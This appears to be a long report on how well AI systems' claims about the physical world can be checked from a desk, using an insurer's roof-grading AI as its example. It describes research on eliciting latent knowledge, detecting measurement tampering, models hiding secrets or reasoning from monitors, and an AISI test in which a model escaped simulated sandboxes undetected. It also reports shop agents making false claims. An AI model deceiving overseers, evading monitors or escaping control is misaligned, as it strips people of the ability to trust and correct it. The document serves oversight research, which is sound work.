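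This can only work if the model has the information. In the vault, the predictor has it because it predicts the results of the system's own plans. A contractor's AI agent that submits a photograph of the wrong job may also have it. But a model that has seen only the leaves above the insurer's damaged roof has no information about the shingles, so questioning it won't reveal their condition.

### Why training may reward answers that look right

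An obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions, using cases that people can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues add a component called the *reporter*, which can draw on the predictor's calculations. They describe two reporters that such training could produce. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has calculated, while the *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video.

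| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it openly | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and deceived the camera | A diamond | Gone | Safe |

If people can judge every training case correctly, the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same scores. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

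The insurer's system could learn the same habit. Suppose it infers from the wind speed and the damage next door that a roof under an oak is probably leaking. If the people labelling the training photographs saw no damage and wrote "sound", training would count the better answer as an error. After enough such examples, the system would learn to describe how a roof looks to someone viewing a photograph.

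Labels from site visits would help because they would reward the direct translator when a photograph misleads people. Christiano and colleagues agree that true labels would be an improvement, and one of their proposals has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. They reject this proposal as a complete solution because the reporter could learn to imitate a very thorough human who checks for every trick people can think of. That reporter would pass every test in training but still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

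They also considered using AI assistants to improve people's understanding. They objected that ordinary training might teach a model things faster than any assistant could explain them, so there could always be tricks people don't yet understand.

These objections reflect the centre's strict standard, which rejects any method that fails in even one plausible case. The centre wants methods that will still work on systems much more capable than people. An insurer can accept a weaker standard. A reporter that recognised every trick a human could think of would be much better than a photograph, even if it failed against a hypothetical machine that understood physics better than any human.

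### Why more cameras may not help in the vault

An owner who can't trust one camera might install more, or keep some of them secret. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) discusses several ideas of this kind.

The simplest approach is to hide extra sensors from the AI system and show their readings to the people who label the training cases, which would reveal some deceptions that the main camera missed. But the system might notice the sensors, or infer their positions from what the owner has done before. A human simulator could then predict all the readings and answer as a person who saw them all would, so it still wouldn't report a deception that none of the sensors revealed.

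The owner could also ask the system what a sensor would have shown if someone had installed it. But the system was trained only with sensors that existed, so it may not answer sensibly about imaginary ones. Even an accurate answer may not help. If the system finds and interferes with every sensor in the room, it would have interfered with this one too, so it would correctly predict a false reading.

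The closest thing to a site visit is a new experiment run after the event, such as building an X-ray machine to see whether the pedestal is empty. The centre worries that the AI system might also control the instruments that record the result. If the system designs the experiment, the experiment itself could do the tampering, and reviewers could not use a suspicious result to infer the state of the room beforehand.

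The centre claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The failures also require a system that can act inside the room. The insurer's system grades photographs and can't tamper with a damp sensor in an attic, so extra sensors would work well there. A system that runs a factory, including its cameras, is much closer to the vault example. The best sensors for checking such a system are ones it can't reach, and one way to provide them is to send an inspector with their own instruments.

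### Four datasets of misleading measurements

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the vault problem testable. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four sets of text examples. Each example described a situation and included several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. In the simplest set, a short computer program might or might not remove a "diamond" from a simulated vault, and three checks reported whether it was still there.

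In the trusted examples, the measurements always matched the truth, as they might when people fully understand what a system is doing. In the untrusted examples, the measurements were sometimes all positive even though the outcome had not occurred. The researchers trained models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn those models into detectors without using the true outcome of any untrusted example.

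They scored each detector only on examples where every measurement looked good. The score was the chance that the detector would rank a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. They also trained detectors on the true answers to see how well a detector could do.

| Dataset | Measurements | The truth to detect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
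| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on a simulated vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Whether it made the profit | The best method helped but was far from perfect |
| Properties of a text | Three features of a rewritten version | Whether the original met a condition | The best method beat the simple ones but fell well short of training on true answers |
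| Computer programs | Five to ten tests | Whether the program is correct | No method clearly beat the simplest ones |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well the methods did on the diamond examples. In one passage they report that all four methods fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers, but in the discussion they write that the methods almost matched it.

One of the more successful methods used disagreement among the measurements. If one check detects the diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal calculations, to distinguish these inconsistent cases from the trusted group. They then used it on cases where all the measurements agreed, hoping that the model's calculations would be similar in successful and failed deceptions. The method seems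 to work best when failed attempts leave clear evidence, which they didn't in the text and program datasets.

The Alignment Research Center continued its work on the vault with a related idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. When the diamond is safe, the cameras agree because they all show the same diamond, but if someone has tampered with them, they agree for some other reason. It might be possible to detect that the reason has changed without understanding the deception.

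The four datasets were an early test with small models. The researchers themselves wrote the deceptions into the examples, and no system was trying to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues expected their methods to fail seriously in some important cases, and they wanted later tests to include systems with an incentive to avoid detection.

Later research has looked more directly at models that conceal what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model finish it. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the secret themselves, so they could easily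 check the answer. A reviewer who gets a model to admit that a roof is damaged still has to find out whether it's true.

### Reading what the model writes

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, so reviewers have a simpler way to look for hidden knowledge. If an agent writes in its reasoning that an image failed to load and then reports the roof as sound, a reviewer who reads the reasoning can catch the discrepancy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as promising but imperfect, and warns that it might be fragile.

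In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported fairly reassuring evidence that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning revealed. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that reasoning would become harder to monitor as models improved. Better basic training helps models solve problems without writing anything down, and some later training can give them more control over what they write.

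In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its researchers had predicted in May that oversight would erode. In the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

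The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

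AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated computer environments while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

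AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But a false report about a roof may be easy to hide and need little reasoning. Writing "sound" when an image hasn't loaded takes far less thought than solving a competition problem, so a model could easily do it without leaving any trace in its reasoning. Reading the reasoning takes little effort and can catch a careless or dishonest agent, but finding nothing suspicious there is weak evidence that the roof is sound.

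### How would anyone know that the detector works?

A detector that could reliably read a model's knowledge would save many visits. But before relying on it, a reviewer needs to know how often it's wrong, which means testing it on cases where somebody already knows the truth. Roger and colleagues could score their detectors only because they had kept the true answers. They also used those answers to choose which methods to present in the main part of their paper. In the stories about profits, the researchers saved money by treating the answers of a language model, GPT-4, as the truth. For a roof, the true answer has to come from somebody who has examined it.

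Even when a detector has a good ranking score, the reviewer must still decide how suspicious a case has to be before anyone acts on it. Suppose that 20 of the insurer's 9,200 passed roofs rest on faked evidence, and that the detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest reports. It would flag 18 fakes and 459 honest reports, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct. The insurer would have to check 477 roofs to find the 18 fakes. That is much better than checking 9,200, but inspectors would still have to visit the flagged roofs. The insurer also couldn't have known the 90% or the 5% without first visiting some roofs, including some that the detector had cleared.

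The insurer could test the detector more cheaply by staging fakes, since it would know they were fake. But staged fakes may be easier to spot than real ones, and AI systems may recognise the test. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one of AISI's tests before release. A detector that works when a system suspects a test may not work in ordinary use. Testing the detector on everyday reports would avoid this problem, but an inspector would have to visit those roofs to find out which reports were true.

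## Whether AI errors about physical things can be seen from a desk

Anyone who reads the evidence carefully can spot many AI mistakes without a special detector. The first difference among the four views is how many mistakes such a reader can catch.

Even when an error leaves a trace in the evidence, the reviewer still has to notice it. In several recent cases, people later checked what an AI system had reported or proposed, and what it took to find the errors varied widely.

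### Forty-one new compounds

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues introduced it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). Chemistry World reported that the team said it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

Nobody can identify a compound by looking at a powder, so A-Lab's software had to infer what the robots had made. After the robots mixed, heated and ground the ingredients, an instrument aimed X-rays at the product. The atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that usually identifies the structure. Two machine-learning models interpreted the peaks, using patterns from known structures and simulated patterns for the target compounds. Another program then calculated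 the pattern that the proposed mixture should give and adjusted the details until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as it could, a method called Rietveld refinement. The software recorded a success if the target made up more than half of the product, and otherwise tried another recipe.

Two months after publication, seven chemists from Princeton and University College London submitted a critique. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. Of the 36 compounds they counted as claimed full successes, they found fault with the analysis of 35, often for more than one reason:

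| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were arranged as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

One of the compounds contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen. In the predicted structure, the magnesium and nickel atoms occupied separate, regular positions, which would have produced extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacked that peak and closely matched a material chemists had studied for years, in which magnesium and nickel share the same positions at random. Five other compounds were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

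The critics did all this from the graphs in the paper's supplement, without handling the powders. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the leftover error, which the graphs also showed.

This is strong evidence for desk review. A visitor who saw the powder in the laboratory would have learned much less than the chemists learned from the graphs. It helped that the claim was partly about novelty, which depends on what other people have published, so no test of the powder alone could have settled it. The developers also helped by publishing a pattern for every compound, which gave the critics much more to check than a list of successes would have.

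### What the correction settled

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 attempts. Then they re-read the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive, because the patterns could also have come from known compounds. (These 36 are not the same list as the 36 that the critics examined, which included the compound that was later removed.)

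Leeman and colleagues faulted 35 analyses out of 36, while the other team confirmed 36 successes out of 40. Much of the gap comes from how the two teams define success. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts an attempt as successful if the atoms are in the predicted order or partly mixed up. Leeman and colleagues regard the mixed-up version as a different material, and usually one that chemists already knew.

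The disagreement over the badly fitting patterns is more substantial. Szymanski and colleagues now report that they can fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target compound, though many of the samples also contain a lot of other material. Their reading deserves some weight because they had the original measurements, while the critics had redrawn graphs, but they were also defending their own work. The claim of novelty clearly no longer stands, but exactly what was in the crucibles is less certain.

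Nobody could identify some of the compounds from the X-ray data alone. X-rays barely distinguish between elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony. For example, the predicted pattern for one tin compound was almost identical to the pattern of a known one. Leeman and colleagues point out that chemists reporting a new material normally have to measure its composition as well, which means testing the powder again with another instrument.

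Other AI predictions have involved the same confusion. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) discusses a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that Microsoft's MatterGen software predicted. When chemists made it, they found that the tantalum and chromium shared the same positions.

Careful reading is also slow compared with the laboratory's output. A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, and the critique of its 43 full and partial successes runs to 29 pages. This gap could grow because AI agents are getting easier access to instruments. According to Zhu and Cai, in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common software layer that could let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device.

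### Experts who knew there were errors to find

The chemists who caught A-Lab's errors were specialists who had chosen to check its results. A reviewer who checks AI reports as a routine task may do much worse, even when all the evidence is available.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-written research reports. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers. In about four-fifths of these, the researchers had planted an error, such as a misattributed citation or a reversal of cause and effect. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing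 them.

The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. Most of the claims were false, so if any verdict other than "supported" counted as catching an error, a person who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored about 80%. On the same assumption, the specialists must have accepted between a quarter and a half of the planted errors, depending on how well they did on the true claims.

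Unlike the hidden damage under the insurer's oak, these errors could be found from a desk. The claims were about published research, so a specialist with enough time could have found the evidence against them in the literature. But Huang and colleagues note that a single difficult claim can take hours to check, so a remote reviewer may still miss such an error.

The specialists did far better as referees. In a second arrangement, an AI agent that disagreed with an existing verdict had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the verdict. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. The specialists and agents achieved that figure together, so it doesn't show that the specialists had become better readers. Still, it is a good reason to add a second reader who has to say what is wrong and why.

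For physical claims, much depends on whether the second reader has different evidence. In the research reports, an agent could find a document that the specialist hadn't read. A second AI system looking at the same photograph of a roof has no other evidence unless someone gives it the permit records or an older picture.

Ordinary reviewers also work under worse conditions than these specialists did. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention. They cite research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. The specialists expected to find errors, whereas someone who has just looked at 50 sound roofs in a row probably doesn't expect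 the next one to be damaged.

### Eggs for a café with no stove

AI systems that run shops constantly make claims about the physical world, some of them absurd. For *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped run it.

On 31 March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, Claude imagined a business deal with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah, who didn't exist. Futurism reports that a cofounder of Andon Labs told Claude it had hallucinated a phone call and that there was no main office. Claude replied that it had signed contracts in person at the office, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is the Simpsons' address. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), mentions that Claude had also claimed to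 be a human in a blue blazer.

Reviewers could reject these claims without a site visit, because a language model can't sign a contract in person. Newer systems still sometimes make similar claims. Luna, an AI agent that has run an Andon Labs shop in San Francisco since April 2026, told NBC News that it would "come by the studio", according to AdvancedAI.

Luna has also made errors that sound reasonable. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) recounts that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop doesn't sell tea. A caller couldn't have known this was false, but someone with the shop's purchase records could have found out in a minute without looking at the shelves.

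At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the mistake was harder to see in the records. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays the company's account that Mona, the AI agent in charge, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas saw the problem as soon as they heard about the order. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An order for 120 eggs looks normal for a café, so a remote reviewer could have caught the mistake only by checking the order against a list of the kitchen's equipment.

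These businesses have people on site because the agents can't do the physical work. The workers give the owners something close to a permanent site visit, but they aren't fully independent of the agents. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. An employee may hesitate to contradict the system that hired them. Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers, and the baristas evidently felt free to complain, because they put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

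The shops are weak evidence about how often such errors can be seen from a desk, because they supply anecdotes and people tell the funny ones. An agent's mistaken report that a delivery had arrived complete would make a dull story, and might well never be discovered. The published errors are therefore bound to look easier to catch than the rest.

### Three hundred and twenty-two proteins

Protein design is the clearest case in which reading isn't enough. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A protein designed to bind to a target, such as a molecule involved in a disease, must fold as intended and then stick to the right part of the target.

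OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, tested a general-purpose AI model on this task. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose the candidates for testing, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) explains. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the candidates and found that 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets.

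All 322 designs had already passed a kind of desk review. The models that helped screen them included Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, according to 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026). Yet 287 of them showed no sign of binding. The designers presumably had no reliable way to pick out the other 35 on a computer, or they would have used it and saved Onava most of the work.

GPT-6.2 can give reasons for its designs. For one target, IL-7Rα, it proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. A remote reviewer could check that the chemistry made sense and that the code ran. But only three designs for IL-7Rα bound, and GPT-6.2 could presumably have given a sensible argument for many of those that didn't. Such an argument only predicts whether a design will bind, so a lab test is still needed to measure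 binding.

The 287 failures aren't false claims in the way the tea order was, because OpenAI didn't assert that every design would bind. People in this field test hundreds of candidates in the hope of finding a few that bind. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19% success rate, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

A low success rate does little harm when every design is tested. At an average rate of 10.9%, a company that made 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one that bound. But the average hides large differences between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the successes by target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. Without testing designs for TrkA, nobody could safely have assumed that the overall rate applied to it.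 The insurer with 9,200 passed roofs is in a much worse position than the protein designers because it acts on the passes without testing any of them.

A desk judgement seems much safer when it concerns a small change to something people have already tested. GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from something that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound to their target. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) could still bind. Appraisal waivers had a similar advantage, because the software was often valuing a house that somebody had already visited.

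OpenAI also reported that its latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time on one computer-scored benchmark for designing a protein around a specified structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. That is a real advance on the benchmark, but the scoring relied on predicted structures, not proteins made in a laboratory. The 322 candidates show that a protein design can score well on a computer and still fail to bind.

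Onava's test also shows only whether a protein binds. A protein that binds may also stick to other things or fall apart, and it would take further tests to show whether it does anything useful or is safe in a patient.

### Photographs

A reviewer at a desk can catch some errors in reading photographs, but not all. A second reader would notice that tape measures the models called tilted were upright, and that the models had described pictures that never arrived. But it took sharper drone pictures to show that satellite images understated hurricane damage.

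A reviewer at a desk can detect some AI-made photographs in insurance claims but not others. A careless fake may show a house with the wrong number of windows, which the reviewer can catch by comparing it with an older aerial image. If the fake agrees with everything in the file, the insurer would have to ask for another picture, from an angle it chooses, or send someone to inspect the house. The claimant wants to be paid, so the insurer is in a good position to insist. By contrast, when an AI system has wrongly passed a roof as sound, nobody is pressing for a visit.

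The table sorts the cases by what exposed the error, or could have.

| Case | What exposed the error | Whether a desk was enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-Lab's claims of new compounds | Outside chemists re-reading the published patterns | Yes |
| A-Lab's four inconclusive compounds | A second reading found the doubt but couldn't resolve it | No, another measurement is needed |
| False claims in research reports | Specialists, helped by a second reader with new evidence | Yes, but specialists alone missed many |
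| Claude's visit to Evergreen Terrace | People who knew the facts | Yes |
| Luna's tea | Records of what the shop orders and sells would do | Yes, with the records |
| Mona's eggs | Staff in the kitchen | Only with a list of the equipment |
| Protein designs that didn't bind | A laboratory test | No |

Desk review worked best when the evidence came from the thing itself and the reviewer could access the raw data. An X-ray pattern measures all or nearly all of what the reviewer needs to check. A photograph of a roof shows only the surface, from one side, and a protein design contains no measurement of the new protein.

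### Sorting the insurer's own errors

An insurer can find out which kind of error its system makes. In the sample of 400 visits, inspectors found 20 damaged roofs that the system had passed. The insurer could mix photographs of those 20 with photographs of roofs the inspectors found sound, and give them all to careful readers who don't know which are which. This uses the hidden tests from the study of research reports, with the inspectors' findings as the known answers.

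Suppose the readers spot damage on 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the sound roofs. Among the 9,200 roofs that the system passed, about 500 are damaged and 8,700 are sound. A careful second reading of every photograph should then find about 300 of the damaged roofs and wrongly flag about 435 sound ones. Like the system, the readers would miss the other 200, including the one under the oak.

The insurer could then compare the cost of reading 9,200 photographs and following up 735 of them with the cost of leaving 300 leaks undiscovered. A better model might also help find those 300, but for the other 200 the insurer would do better to spend the money on a different kind of evidence, such as a moisture sensor or an inspector. Twenty cases are too few for a firm answer, since the true share that readers can spot might be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. But the insurer can keep the photographs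 from each round of visits and repeat the exercise as it finds more missed faults.

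## Whether the reporting party adapts to the checks

An insurer that keeps the findings from each round of visits assumes that the next round will resemble the last. That assumption is safe only if nobody changes their behaviour because of the checks.

Economists have run field experiments on whether people adapt to checks on their reports, mostly with people who could make money from a false report. The results show fairly clearly that checks can change behaviour, but adding more checks sometimes achieves very little.

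### When a check is enough to deter

A *spot check* is a random, usually unannounced site visit to test a claim. The 400 roof visits were chosen at random to measure how often the AI system was wrong. Spot checks can also discourage people from making false claims, but only if those who get caught face consequences.

Suppose a roofer gains an amount *g* by reporting a repair that never took place. If a check exposes the false report, the roofer loses the gain and pays a penalty *F* as well. When the chance of detection is *p*, the false report is worth on average:

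(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*

It stops paying when this is zero or less, which happens when:

*p* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *F*)

If the penalty is nine times the gain (*g* = 1 and *F* = 9), a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter the roofer. If the roofer only has to give the money back, *F* is 0 and only certain detection is enough.

The chance of detection depends on both how often the insurer visits and how often a visit catches a false report. If a visit catches only half of the false reports, visiting 10% of the jobs gives a 5% chance of detection, and the insurer has to visit 20% to reach 10%. If inspectors also wrongly penalise 5% of the honest roofers they visit, honest work carries a risk too, and the required visit rate rises to about 22%.

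The formula assumes that the roofer knows the odds of a visit, cares only about the average result and faces the same odds on every job. The last assumption is the easiest to break, because a roofer who finds out which tenth of the jobs will be visited can do those properly and skimp on the rest without risking a visit.

### Village roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had about $8,800 of public money to spend. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them. The others faced the usual chance of about 4%.

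To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig ten core samples at random points in each finished road and estimate how much material was in it. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, and Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with the cost in the village's accounts. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals any, so the team built four short test roads to measure normal losses. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers in advance, so the villagers couldn't prepare for them as they could for the auditors.

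About 27.7% of road spending was missing in villages with the usual odds of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Most versions of the analysis gave a drop of around eight percentage points, though one gave a drop of 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance. The villages accurately reported prices, which are much easier to verify from a desk, but cheated on quantities by billing for rocks and labour that never went into the road.

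The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the reduction. Auditors visited some villages during construction as well as afterwards, but the reduction was no larger in those villages.

Almost a fifth of the money disappeared even when an audit was certain. The chance of being caught and punished was much lower than the chance of being audited. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually missing receipts or skipped procedures, which are weak evidence of theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly had to fear having the findings read out at a public meeting or losing the next election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that audits cut the missing share to about 6%.

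Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors didn't check who was related to whom, so this may have been a substitute for stealing materials. Olken notes that there could be innocent reasons, such as relatives working harder.

The experiment also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40%, but had little effect on the total amount missing. The invitations reduced missing wages, presumably because workers notice when they aren't paid, but had no effect on missing rocks. An insurer that relies on homeowners to report bad roofing could similarly expect many complaints about leaks but very few about thin underlay.

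### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants. Half of them, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
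- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, well above the average of about 24,000 that plants had been paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without notice and typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

The old system worked poorly. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements. The engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The table shows the results for airborne particles from boiler chimneys.

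| Share of readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors' reports | Engineers' rechecks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by around 80%, but the gap in the bottom row shows that some continued.

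Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. This is probably the most important result for a remote reviewer, because anyone who measured those firms' accuracy where the rechecks applied would have badly overestimated it elsewhere.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Some of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained above the limit.

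Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rechecks. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that pay had a separate effect. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been rechecked, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. But rechecks alone would have left the plants free to hire whichever auditor was most lenient.

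### Twice the inspections, about the same pollution

The same researchers also tried increasing inspections with the Gujarat regulator while the audit experiment was under way. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing the plants itself. The number of inspections more than doubled, according to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

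Compliance rose only slightly in the trial. Makofske, summarising it, reports that plants noticed the extra scrutiny and received more citations, but that average emissions didn't change.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the random inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It also saved its costly penalties for extreme polluters. A 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because the plant was less likely to be an extreme polluter. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

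The formula helps explain this. For a plant moderately over the limit, *F* was close to zero, so raising the chance of detection changed little. For the worst plants, *F* could be severe. In the year before the audit experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. The audit reform may have worked better because it gave the regulator accurate readings from plants it was willing to punish, though nobody tested this directly.

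It is hard to use the same visits both to measure how common faults are and to reduce them. Random visits give an unbiased estimate, but in Gujarat they did little to reduce faults. Targeted visits did more to reduce pollution, but they reached unusually dirty plants, so their readings would have been a poor guide to the rest.

### The air on the days nobody measures it

Every sixth day, many American air monitors collect a sample that counts towards legal limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data covering 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013 and found that pollution was 1.6% lower on those days.

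The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was over 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. There was also no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly ran on the same calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit to enforce. This pattern is hard to explain unless somebody was responding to the rules.

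Local governments may have contributed to the gap. They were about 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't explain the whole gap. But local officials, unlike most factories, have recent readings and know when their county is close to the limit.

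If the EPA had chosen the days at random, the one-in-six chance of measurement would have exceeded the 10% threshold in the roofer example. On a fixed calendar, the chance is 100% on one day and zero on the other five. The EPA used a fixed calendar because technicians have to collect the filters by hand and a random schedule costs more.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined data from 2014 to 2020 and found about 9% more fine-particle pollution when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were off, although Zou had found no clear gap at such sites. It was inconclusive for monitors on a one-in-six-day schedule, where Zou's gap was clearest. It also found pollution about 4% higher when monitors meant to run every day were off, which the published calendar can't explain. Agencies could have scheduled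 maintenance for days when they expected bad air, as the office suggests, but a wildfire could also pollute the air and knock out a monitor at the same time. The office found no proof of malice at any particular site.

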